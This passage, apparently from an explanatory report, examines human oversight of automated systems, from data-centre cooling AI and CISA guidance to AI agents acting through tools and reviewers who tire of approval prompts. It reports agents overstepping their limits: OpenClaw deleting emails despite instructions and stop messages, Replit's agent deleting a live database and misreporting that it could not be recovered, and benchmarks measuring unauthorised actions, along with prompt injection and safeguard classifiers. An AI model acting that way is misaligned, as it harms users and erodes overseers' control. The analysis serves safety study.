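Two-layer verification checks the proposed settings twice, regardless of the model's confidence. The cloud software first compares them with a list of constraints that the data centre's operators wrote. The local control system then checks them against its own constraints. The cloud software has write access to the cooling plant, but the local system holds the final limits, so a fault in the cloud should not be enough to remove them.

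The cloud software and the plant also stay in constant contact. Otherwise, a plant that lost contact might keep following an old instruction even as the weather changed.

If the pump slows anyway, continuous monitoring checks whether the AI has broken a safety constraint. A violation triggers the next safeguard, an automatic failover to a neutral state. The software makes this transfer smoothly because a sudden change could also disturb the plant. The on-site rules that controlled the cooling before the AI took over remain available as a backup.

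The last safeguard is human override, which lets an operator leave AI control at any time and gives her instructions precedence over the software's. It is the only one of the eight that relies on a person noticing a problem. At Ines's bank, by contrast, an analyst who stopped reading alerts would have removed the only check.

Google also confined the software to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller energy savings in return for safety and reliability. RealPage, by contrast, trained its advisors to push for wider auto-accept limits. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured, but it said that operators kept full control of the boundaries, so the people who would have to deal with an overheated server hall could refuse a wider range.

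When direct control began, the plants used 12% less energy for each unit of cooling than before. After about nine months, the improvement was around 30%. Gamble and Gao attribute the gain to more training data, but these figures compare the plants with their own past performance, so maintenance or other changes might also have contributed. The earlier 40% figure came from a single site and the 30% figure is an average over several, so the difference doesn't mean that operators had done better than the software.

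### Why cooling is an easier case

The operators whose approval disappeared had asked for the change and could reverse it. Job applicants and bank customers had no such choice.

Errors in cooling are also much easier to detect. If the software chooses bad settings, a temperature sensor shows it within minutes, and Google's own servers are at risk. But when a bank freezes an honest customer's account, its data may look the same as if it had stopped a thief.

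A bank could copy the limits, the fallback and the override. Automatic failover is harder to copy, because it needs a signal that something has gone wrong. The bank could create one by having staff investigate a random sample of freezes every day. If more than a set share turned out to be mistakes, the software would stop freezing accounts and send the cases to analysts instead.

The description of the safeguards comes from Google itself and leaves out how often the automatic failover was triggered and how often operators left AI control. Those numbers would be the best evidence of how well the design worked.

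### The technology since 2018

A later system, based on Google's, was tested more carefully. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane at a university campus and at a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran each cooling plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand, and left out the two hours after each handover. The AI used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13% less at the other.

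These savings are smaller than Google's, but the evidence for them is stronger. Trane had also tuned its rules before the test, so the AI was compared with better rules than an average building uses. Even so, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

Gao co-founded a company in 2019 to sell this kind of control to other sites, according to Phaidra's *Built on operational expertise*. Results elsewhere vary. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14–21% in a production data centre in 2025. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) cites 3% to 5.5% at a site in the tropics and describes the use of such methods in production-scale data centres as early-stage. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may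 be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve.

It is hard to tell how much the software contributes at Google today. Google reports that in 2025 its data centres used 9 units of energy on overheads such as cooling and power distribution for every 100 units used for computing. Even if cooling accounted for all of that overhead, a 30% saving on cooling would have reduced total energy use by only about 3%. At Google's scale, that would save a lot of money, but it is little reason to accept a serious risk of overheating.

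### Advisory mode, closed loop and the switch between them

In advisory mode, an operator carries out the AI system's suggestions, while in closed loop the system carries them out itself. Engineers also use "closed loop" for any controller that measures a result and corrects it, as a thermostat does. A plant in advisory mode has many of these controllers. Each keeps one machine at its target, called a setpoint, and the AI suggests what the setpoints should be.

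Engineers can test a new system in stages before they let it act automatically. *LC-Opt* (2025) sets out a way to do this for data-centre cooling. The software first runs in a simulation, then on a small physical test rig. It then runs in "shadow mode", where it reads live data from a real data centre but only logs what it would do, so operators can compare its decisions with those of the existing controls. It starts to control equipment only after these tests, again in phases. The payments team at Ines's bank could have run its filter in shadow mode for a month to see which transfers it would have declined.

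In the experiments with Trane, the old rules controlled the building by default. The building accepted the AI's recommendations only after the operator of its management system flipped a switch. The AI lost control automatically if it broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. Trane or the AI team could also disable it by hand. After that, somebody at Trane had to flip the switch again to resume AI control. By contrast, auto-accept in rental software keeps accepting prices until a person turns it off.

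Who approves the switch to automatic control varies from place to place. At Google, two executives chose automation, and the operators at each site could still leave it. Official guidance recommends involving senior leadership, plant engineers and security staff, and putting an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing change management process. Under such a process, someone typically has to propose a change, test it and get it approved before it reaches the equipment, whereas the bank's payments team had nobody to ask.

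But one approval can cover a system that keeps changing. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day and relied mainly on automated tests to decide whether to deploy a new version. One test, for example, checked whether the model correctly predicted the effect of switching off a chiller. An operator who turned on automatic control on Monday was relying on those tests to catch problems in any new versions deployed later that week.

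### Electricity, water and chemical plants

The main official guidance, which is voluntary, is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the guidance on 3 December 2025 with other US agencies and partners from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

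The guidance advises operators to limit AI's active control of such equipment without a human in the loop. It states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Wherever possible, it recommends that a plant send data out to an AI system instead of giving the system a permanent connection into the plant, which in effect favors read access. The guidance also recommends that logs identify the AI separately from any human user, which would remove the ambiguity in Griffin's sample record about who applied a freeze.

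Electricity companies mostly describe AI as an adviser. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as decision support that gives control-room staff real-time recommendations. PJM (2024), which runs a large grid in the eastern US, wrote that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight". In *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, Wills writes that AI in power plants analyses data, spots faults and helps operators decide faster.

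The division has exceptions. CISA notes that some modern local controllers already run small predictive models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a safe state. Some industrial devices also come with AI built in, so a plant could acquire automatic control by replacing a part. The agencies therefore advise plants to make vendors disclose AI features in their contracts and let the operator switch them off.

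Less is public about water and chemical plants. The guidance covers dams, wastewater treatment and systems that deliver chemicals, and the water industry's security network passed it on to its members the next day (WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025)). But the guidance does not include the number of plants that let AI control their equipment.

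### Can anyone supervise a decision every few seconds?

A person cannot approve every action in closed-loop control. The system that Luo and colleagues tested compared up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings and chose one every five minutes, or 288 times a day. An operator who spent two minutes reviewing each choice would need nearly ten hours a day for one building, and could hardly judge in that time whether a better combination existed.

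Electricity grids leave even less time. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has seen data centres and other large users cut their demand, or make it swing rapidly, within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026). The danger comes from the customers' equipment, not from an AI running the grid, but a person in the control room is too slow in either case.

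NERC responded by moving the human work earlier. In May 2026 it issued voluntary guidelines that extend to the owners of large loads and the makers of their equipment. It also issued an alert with seven essential actions for grid companies, which had to respond by 3 August, as ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) explains. The alert covers matters such as modelling, commissioning and protection, which engineers can settle before anything goes wrong.

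People can control a fast system in the same way, by deciding what it may do instead of approving each action. They set its limits, choose when it runs in closed loop, shut it down and decide how to recover.

Setting limits takes more skill than it seems to. Luo and colleagues needed 59 constraints on the AI's actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, such as water temperature. Building managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list them all in advance. Some constraints contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted action, so control went back to the old rules. Others were so tight that even the old rules did not meet them.

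The software can guarantee that it will not choose a forbidden setting, but it can only predict whether the water will stay cool enough, because that also depends on the weather and how many people are in the building. About 5% of the time, it also tried a promising but uncertain action to learn from the result, which makes the limits more important.

Enforcing a limit also depends on the sensor used to check it. In one case, the supply water was limited to 45°F, as measured by a sensor on a shared pipe. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the shared one, so the AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the shared sensor to exactly 45°F. An operator approving each setting might have rejected 47°F, which would have wasted energy. But if the shared sensor had been the faulty one, the AI would have supplied water at 47°F while appearing to respect the limit. CISA recommends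 using alternative sensors to catch this kind of error.

Enforcing limits outside the model helps prevent unsafe actions. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to imitate existing controls and then corrects its unsafe choices before they take effect. The method produced far fewer temperature violations than building the safety goal into the model's training reward.

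CISA warns that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. It suggests requiring a person to step in at safety thresholds or changes of state. For example, a plant could let the AI adjust water temperature by a degree or two but require an operator's approval to start or stop a chiller. The operator would then review a few important decisions a day instead of 288 routine ones. Luo and colleagues barred chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours, and a limit like that would give the operator time to consider each request.

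After a shutdown, someone has to find out what went wrong and decide when the AI can safely take over again. A manual restart adds no protection if operators switch the AI back on as soon as the alarm stops. Under the guidance, plants should include AI failures in their incident plans, along with ways to bypass or replace the AI system.

### Manual skill after the loop closes

An operator who can shut the AI down needs to know how to run the plant without it. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode these manual skills, though it offers no measurements of the loss. (The general research on skill loss belongs with the question of why reviewers stop catching errors.)

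Advisory mode does not necessarily preserve the skill either. Google's operators had to enter the settings themselves, but they copied them from an email for months. That would have given them more practice at data entry than at choosing settings, though they learned some things from the software, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines.

If the AI fails, Google's first fallback is a set of automatic rules, so nobody has to take over a whole cooling plant by hand immediately. Engineers need to maintain these rules too. If they replace a chiller and update only the AI, the rules may no longer suit the plant when the AI fails.

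The Trane experiments avoided this problem by accident, because the plant ran on the old rules every other day. A plant could deliberately return to its old rules one day a month, with operators making some of the adjustments themselves. If the AI saves 30% on cooling, this would reduce the average saving to about 29%. CISA also recommends training staff to check the AI's output by other means, including vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

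## AI agents: from suggesting to acting through tools

The AI that ran Trane's cooling plants could change about a dozen settings that engineers had chosen in advance. An AI agent is an AI model that works in steps towards a goal and acts through software tools. Its list of possible actions is much easier to extend, because a user can connect a mailbox, a database or a web browser in a few minutes.

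### How text becomes an action

A language model produces only text. Suppose Dana, the recruiter with 1,000 applicants, asks an assistant built on such a model to tell a candidate that her interview has moved to Thursday. Without tools, the assistant drafts an email, and Dana reads it, copies it into her mail program and sends it.

To let the model act, a developer connects it to an ordinary program called the host. The host adds a description of each available tool to the text the model receives, giving the tool's name, what it does and what information it requires. A tool for sending email might require a recipient, a subject and a message.

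The model can then write a tool call, which is a request to run a function in other software. A tool call is also text, but in a fixed format that the host can recognise. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example `remove_file(path="Downloads/preview.png", mode="trash")`. With `mode` set to `"trash"`, the user can restore the file for 30 days, but another value would delete it permanently.

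The host reads the tool call and runs the function. Nothing happens outside the conversation until the function runs, so the natural place to stop and ask the user is just before that. The host then gives the model the result, such as a confirmation or a list of unread emails, and the model writes either another tool call or a reply. A long task can repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

The host also needs credentials, usually the user's own login or an access token (a string of characters that other software accepts in place of a password). When Dana's assistant sends an email, the mail server checks whether Dana's account is allowed to send email. Because it is, the message goes out in her name, though the server cannot check whether she wanted to send it.

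An agent can often reach the same action system by several routes. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) explains that ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's Google login, or by running code with an access token. Removing the dedicated tool doesn't cut off access if the agent still has the browser.

### From drafting to sending

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools to any agent that supports the standard. Companies that publish one include Griffin, the UK bank whose API can freeze accounts.

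Suppose Dana's employer approved her assistant as a program that drafts text. She later adds a mail connector so the assistant can look up candidates' earlier messages. The connector comes with four tools, which search mail, read messages, save drafts and send messages.

| What Dana does | What the assistant can do | What happens before an email goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the assistant without tools | Write text | Dana copies the text and sends it herself |
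| Adds the mail connector | Search, read, save drafts and send | The host asks Dana to approve the email |
| Clicks "don't ask again" | Search, read, save drafts and send | Nothing |

The model is the same in all three rows. The payments team at Ines's bank had to write a program to turn fraud scores into declined transfers, while Dana needed only two clicks. Neither went through the department that approved the assistant.

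An agent's powers can grow without any change to the agent. If an administrator lets Dana's account edit the applicant database, an assistant that uses her login to reach that database can edit it too. The administrator was deciding what Dana should be able to do, and may not know the assistant exists.

### What agents' tools do

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected public MCP servers from GitHub and a registry called Smithery. Filtering out duplicates, documentation and unrelated code left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model sorted the tools into three types: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's label 81% of the time.

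Only 36% of the published tools were action tools, while the rest only read or analyse. But Stein found that action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The increase came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These are especially hard to supervise by type, because the same mouse click can open a weather forecast or pay an invoice.

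The 65% is based on download counts, which Stein could find for 3,854 servers. A download records an installation, not a tool call, so the figure doesn't measure the share of agents' actions that change something. Anyone who installs a mail server to search old messages, for example, also installs its tool for sending new ones. The counts also leave out many connectors that people add to chatbots from a menu, and Stein cautions that they may mostly show what developers are trying out. The starting figure is uncertain too, because it dates from November 2024, the month MCP came out.

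Even so, the trend towards action is plausible, and it mostly involves work with moderate stakes, such as editing files. Stein singles out financial transactions as an area where potentially high-stakes tools are growing fast.

### How much people let agents do alone

People who use a tool that can act may or may not approve each of its actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, which at the time asked for approval of every action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%.

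Part of this difference may come from who keeps using the agent. Programmers who dislike supervising it step by step and don't trust it to run alone have probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.) Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users had moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in. That is a reasonable way to supervise a coding agent, because most mistakes in code can be undone. It works badly for an action that takes a second and can't be reversed, like sending Dana's email to the wrong candidate.

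The study also examined 998,481 tool calls from businesses and developers who build products on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call from its context and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Some of the calls may have been tests with no real effect.

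The 0.8% is a share of calls, not tasks, and amounts to about 8,000 irreversible calls in the sample. If a task took 50 calls and each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of tasks would include at least one irreversible action. The real share is probably lower, because irreversible actions will tend to cluster in certain kinds of work, and software engineering made up nearly half of the calls.

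People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### Rules that allow almost anything

Claude Code users can write allow-rules, a form of auto-accept that lets certain kinds of command run without a request for approval. These rules give users an option between approving every action and approving none. A narrow rule might cover a command that lists the files in a folder.

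Many users write much wider rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had created an allow-rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. About 5% allowed every such command. Another 43% had rules that allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python. Anthropic treats these narrower-looking rules as practically equivalent to allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files, upload data or run other commands.

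It is unclear whether these two percentages refer to all users or only to those with rules. If they refer to all users, nearly half had given the agent almost unlimited permission. If they refer only to those with rules, about a quarter of all users had. The share with allow-rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Besides setting allow-rules, users can stop the approval requests by switching to a mode that bypasses approval altogether. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began in that mode. An auditor who read only the product's default settings in June would have wrongly concluded that a person approved every action.

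In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it considers destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent goes back to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode ignores very broad allow-rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

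### An instruction to suggest

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and not to act until she said so, an arrangement called advisory mode in cooling plants.

OpenClaw began deleting Yue's emails. Willison (2026) describes screenshots in which she asked at 6:00 p.m. what was going on, then sent three messages in three minutes telling it to stop. The agent kept going. A comment in its commands described a plan to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was working. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

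Yue had tried the same approach on a small test inbox, where it worked well. She says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the host replaces the older parts with a summary. The summary left out her instruction not to act.

This is Yue's own diagnosis, and nobody has published a full technical analysis. But it fits what happened, and it explains why the test inbox misled her. In the test, the agent could read the instruction and obeyed it, so Yue didn't see what would happen when the instruction was gone.

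### Why an instruction is not a permission limit

An instruction is part of the text a model receives, and it changes how likely the model is to make particular tool calls. A permission limit is part of the host or the action system, outside the model, and determines what happens to a tool call after the model writes it.

OpenClaw had write access to Yue's mailbox from the start, even while it was only making suggestions. If she had given it a token that could read email but not delete it, the model might well have produced the same commands after the compaction, but the mail server would have refused them. The local control systems at Google's data centres protected the cooling plants in the same way.

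Instructions can fail for reasons other than compaction. An attacker can plant contrary instructions in the emails and web pages an agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. A model can also misread an instruction or give it less weight than the task. The same software had to process Yue's messages telling OpenClaw to stop, so those messages could fail in the same ways as the original instruction.

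Permission limits are crude. A mail server can forbid deletion, but it can't enforce "delete only what I wouldn't miss". Users express that sort of boundary in ordinary language, and even people disagree about what it covers. In *DelegationBench*, three computer science students judged whether an agent should take a proposed action. About 81% of their votes favoured the action when the user had asked for it, and 53% still did when the user had asked for something narrower, such as reviewing the calendar instead of changing it.

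A useful agent needs instructions as well as limits. The limits should prevent any action the user could not tolerate if the instructions failed, which for Yue was deleting her email.

### How often agents overstep

Two research teams published tests of this problem in October 2026. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks in simulated workplaces and homes. For each task, they wrote down the instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions would go beyond it. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum, but doesn't authorise it to post there.

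The researchers left the forbidden actions technically possible, so that only the instruction prohibited them. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three different host programs, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations.

Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so a finished task doesn't show that the agent behaved well. A user who checks only the result would miss these actions. More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of unauthorised actions (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). The host program affected the rate for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two hosts and 19% in the third, so a company can change how an agent behaves by moving the same model to different software.

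In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under the kind of ordinary pressure any task can involve (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). This may be because developers have trained models harder against attacks than against excessive helpfulness.

The 19.2% may overstate how often agents exceed their instructions in everyday tasks, because Zhang and colleagues built the test around situations in which agents had already gone wrong and left out permission limits that real deployments often have. The figure could also be too low, because they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed, and the tasks were short, like the one in which the agent still followed Yue's instruction.

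Agents asked the user a question before finishing in only 32% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference held after the researchers controlled for model, host and type of task, though it doesn't prove that asking was the cause.

*DelegationBench* suggests that models ask the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging whether to do it. Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and let them choose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. He then had them carry out the same 48 scenarios with simulated tools. All ten asked the user less often in the second test. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell the most, from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unknown because the tests differed in several ways, including that the second never mentioned permission. But a buyer who relies on a model's answers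 to "should you do this?" may expect it to act more cautiously than it does.

When Pochampally gave three of the models a written rule that settled the matter, they followed it with 97% to 100% accuracy. This suggests that clear instructions can work well, but it is less reassuring about Yue's case, because her instruction was clear and the agent apparently no longer had it.

### What users report

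In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent carrying out a task in a way its user didn't expect.

"Role boundary violation", where an agent leaves the role its user gave it, accounted for only 0.8% of them. In one case, a user wanted recommendations about a piece of writing, but the agent started rewriting it. "Under-escalation", where an agent takes a consequential step without asking, accounted for 4.2%, compared with 1.2% for complaints that agents asked too often. Work outside the scope of the task accounted for another 7.5%.

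These percentages describe what people post about, which is a poor guide to how often failures happen. In a follow-up study with 73 frequent agent users, Mittal and colleagues found no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many participants had experienced it. The classifier that searched the posts also missed about a third of the failures in a human-checked sample.

In the follow-up study, participants tended to rate the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. They considered under-escalation both serious and hard to catch, which makes sense because if the agent never asks, the user may not learn that there was anything to decide.

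Participants who had experienced a failure most often proposed changing their instructions to prevent another, but when an agent had overstepped its authority, they leaned towards changing its permissions. Changing permissions is the sounder response if the agent did something its user can't risk happening again.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live production database. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good.

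The agent's explanation, according to Tom's Hardware, was that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible explanation without access to its earlier calculations, and this agent had just been wrong about the recovery.

In a post reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. He promised a refund and an investigation. Replit began automatically separating development databases, which programmers use for testing, from production databases. It also improved its system for restoring data and announced a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without putting live code at risk.

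The code freeze was only an instruction, whereas separating the databases limits what the agent is permitted to do. An agent without credentials for the production database can't delete it, even if it ignores the freeze. The planning-only mode lets users limit the agent to giving advice, which Yue tried to do with a one-sentence instruction.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

A system at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to four people cited in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Employees said the company treated such agents as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, although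 they normally would have.

Amazon disputes much of this account. It attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role, meaning someone set up the access permissions wrongly, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also stresses that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted Amazon about it. Employees told the Financial Times about a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon says the claim that it affected AWS is false.

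Amazon is right that the role was at fault, and an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment. But an engineer who meant to fix a small problem would probably have hesitated before deleting the whole environment. Broad permissions had been fairly safe because the people who held them rarely used them fully. That informal protection no longer applies when an agent inherits those permissions.

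Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The authorisation request lets the engineer refuse an action, while the permissions determine how much damage an approved action can do. Amazon did not say in its statement whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned the requests off.

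The argument resumed in March 2026, after a series of outages in Amazon's online shopping business. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reported that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone deleted the reference to AI before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause.

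Whatever the cause, Amazon responded both times by adding a human check. After the December interruption, it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. In March, it decided that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The December rule is easier to enforce because it applies to everyone who wants to change a production system, while the March rule depends on knowing which changes an AI helped to write.

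## Why reviewers stop catching errors

After its outages, Amazon had more people check changes before they took effect. This helps only if the reviewers spot the harmful changes. That depends partly on how much time they have, which can be calculated in advance, and partly on how carefully they check a request after approving fifty harmless ones in a row.

### The arithmetic of review

Two formulas cover the basic problem. The catch rate is the share of harmful cases that reviewers stop.

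time per case = reviewers × working time ÷ cases

missed errors = cases × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a company's AI agents make 1,000 requests for approval a day, ten of them harmful. Two reviewers who each spend six hours a day on the requests have about 43 seconds for each one. If they catch nine of the harmful requests, one gets through, but if they catch only half, five do.

The company then adds more agents but no more reviewers, and the requests rise to 3,000 a day. The reviewers now have 14 seconds for each. With 30 harmful requests and the same 50% catch rate, 15 would get through. But if the hurry also cuts the catch rate to 20%, 24 get through. Three times the work has produced nearly five times the missed errors. (Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds a claim, can hardly have caught anything.)

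A low error rate also makes bad reviewing hard to notice. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 requests without reading them is right 99% of the time, and her manager sees an empty queue.

### One dangerous command in a long session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous request from a coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it ran nothing dangerous.)

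The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Here is what those rates would mean for the company with 1,000 requests a day, ten of them harmful:

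| Who checks | Catch rate | Harmful requests missed per day | Missed in 250 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very careful reviewer (assumed) | 90% | 1 | 250 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 8.3 | 2,075 |
| Testers on average | 13.6% | 8.6 | 2,160 |
| Testers after 50 prompts | 5% | 9.5 | 2,375 |
| Auto mode | 89% | 1.1 | 275 |

Keeping the testers as a second check would have added little. They blocked only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, while auto mode blocked 800 that they approved. The testers and auto mode together would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

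However, the code wasn't the testers' own, and damage to the test environment would have harmed nobody, so some of them may have approved a command they would have refused at work. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI agents, accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approval requests. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks on agents.

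The artificial setting casts more doubt on the 13.6% figure than on the decline, because testers had as little at stake at the start of a session as at the end. But fatigue may not be the only cause of the decline. After 50 harmless prompts, testers had some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and those who reached 50 may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026, using only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This was not an experiment, because users chose their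 own mode, and those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

### Approving 97% of prompts and rejecting 39% of plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove this. If 10 of a company's 1,000 requests should be rejected, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

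The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Plans are written in ordinary language, come before users have lost track of the task, and give them something to disagree with. Many of these rejections are probably about taste or method rather than danger, so they don't prove that users would spot a harmful step in a plan. But they show that people will read what an agent proposes and argue with it when the question is worth their time.

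People also did much better in an experiment with plainly worded requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

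Participants also distinguished between the seven actions. Of 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. However, their task was much easier than a working day of reviewing. They judged only 18 actions, more than a third of which were out of bounds, while the two reviewers with 1,000 requests would see one harmful request in a hundred.

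### Prompts that hide the effect

Extra time doesn't help if the prompt leaves out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically. In 31 cases, some of them among those 80, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

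A harmful result can also come from several steps that each look fine. Suppose Dana, the recruiter, forbids her assistant to give applicants' home addresses to an outside agency. The assistant asks to copy the applicant list into a folder, and she approves. An hour later it asks to share the folder with the agency, and she approves that too, which gives the agency the addresses. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a screen that restates what the user wanted and shows the combined effect of the steps. Reviewers who used it approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster than those who saw the same evidence in a log. The sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals, but the faster decisions suggest that better information need not slow reviewers down.

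Many people who use AI agents in software work say they don't read permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of these users and surveyed another 115. About 48% of those surveyed said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said, "I'm not going to read anything."

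These figures are self-reported, and the 48% looks high beside the 13.6% of testers who refused the dangerous command. But the answers suggest that people direct their attention sensibly. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. This works only when the dangerous request looks unusual, so it doesn't help with a routine-looking command such as `python3 setup.py`.

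### Following the machine's opinion

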